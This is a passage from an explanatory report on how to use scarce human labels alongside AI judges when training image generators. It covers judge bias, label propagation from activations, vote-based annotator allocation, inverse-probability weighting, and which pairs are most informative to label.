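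Calibrating the vote shares as in the previous section needs even fewer labels, but it averages over different kinds of image. The DeDPO correction can distinguish between these kinds if the generator does.

We also need human labels to decide whether a judge's preference is a bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tests a method that removes language models' preference for long answers. On one set of summaries, where people also gave longer ones higher scores, removing the judge's preference for length lowered its score for finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. Similarly, penalising glossy images would be a mistake if the generator's users like them.

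A developer can train a new judge for tastes that no existing judge captures. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) used 500 human-labelled pairs to train a small classifier on a language model's internal activations. The classifier then labelled up to 50,000 more pairs. Models trained on these labels consistently beat models trained directly on the 500 pairs. On one dataset, the classifier matched the human labels only 57% to 62% of the time, but that dataset's annotators agree with one another only about 63% of the time.

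Galatolo and Beloucif also examined preferences from people of many backgrounds. Ordinary preference training made the preferred and rejected answers harder to tell apart in the model's activations. A judge tuned to mainstream taste may therefore be a poor choice for a group with different preferences. The same approach could work with a VLM's image features, but the study covers only text.

### Which pairs should people label?

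It seems natural to send people the pairs on which the judges disagree. *CropReward* (2026) describes an image project that did something similar. It collected human choices between different crops of the same photograph, for 106,995 pairs. Five general models that can read images voted on each pair first, and the votes determined how many people would see it:

| Models' votes | People assigned |
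|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2 |
| Four votes for one verdict, or a 3–1–1 split | 4 |
| 3–2 or 2–2–1 split | 6 |

The annotators, 20 graduate students, didn't see the models' votes. If they disagreed, another person reviewed the pair. This directs effort to the hard pairs, and the two people assigned to each pair on which the models were unanimous can still catch errors that the models share. The method makes good use of a large budget but doesn't remove the need for one, because it requires at least 214,000 human judgements.

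Even with a small budget, a developer needs to label some unanimous pairs to find out whether the judges share errors. In the earlier example of five judges with shared errors, skipping these pairs would miss about 65% of the majority's wrong labels. If the judges' errors were independent, it would miss fewer than 2%.

One compromise is to sample the two groups at different rates. Suppose a pool has 6,000 unanimous and 4,000 disputed pairs, and people label a random 5% of the first group and 25% of the second, 1,300 pairs in all. In H and J_sample, each labelled pair is then weighted by 1 divided by its chance of selection: 20 for a unanimous pair and 4 for a disputed one. Zhu and colleagues prove that the loss remains unbiased with the right weights. However, because unanimous pairs have the larger weight, a few careless human labels on them can have a large effect.

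If the labels are meant to train a new judge instead, the best pairs are different. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, studied reward models for text and concluded that people should label varied examples with moderate differences in reward. In the simplest case, the judge has to learn the weight of a single quality. The information in one comparison is then proportional to

d² · p · (1 − p)

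where d is the difference in that quality and p is the probability that people choose the better image. Two identical images provide no information because d is zero, and a hopelessly one-sided pair provides almost none because everyone gives the same answer. If one unit of quality is worth one point of reward, the most informative pairs differ by 2.4 points, and about 92% of people choose the better image. Near-ties, on which judges are most likely to disagree, are therefore not the best pairs for training a judge.
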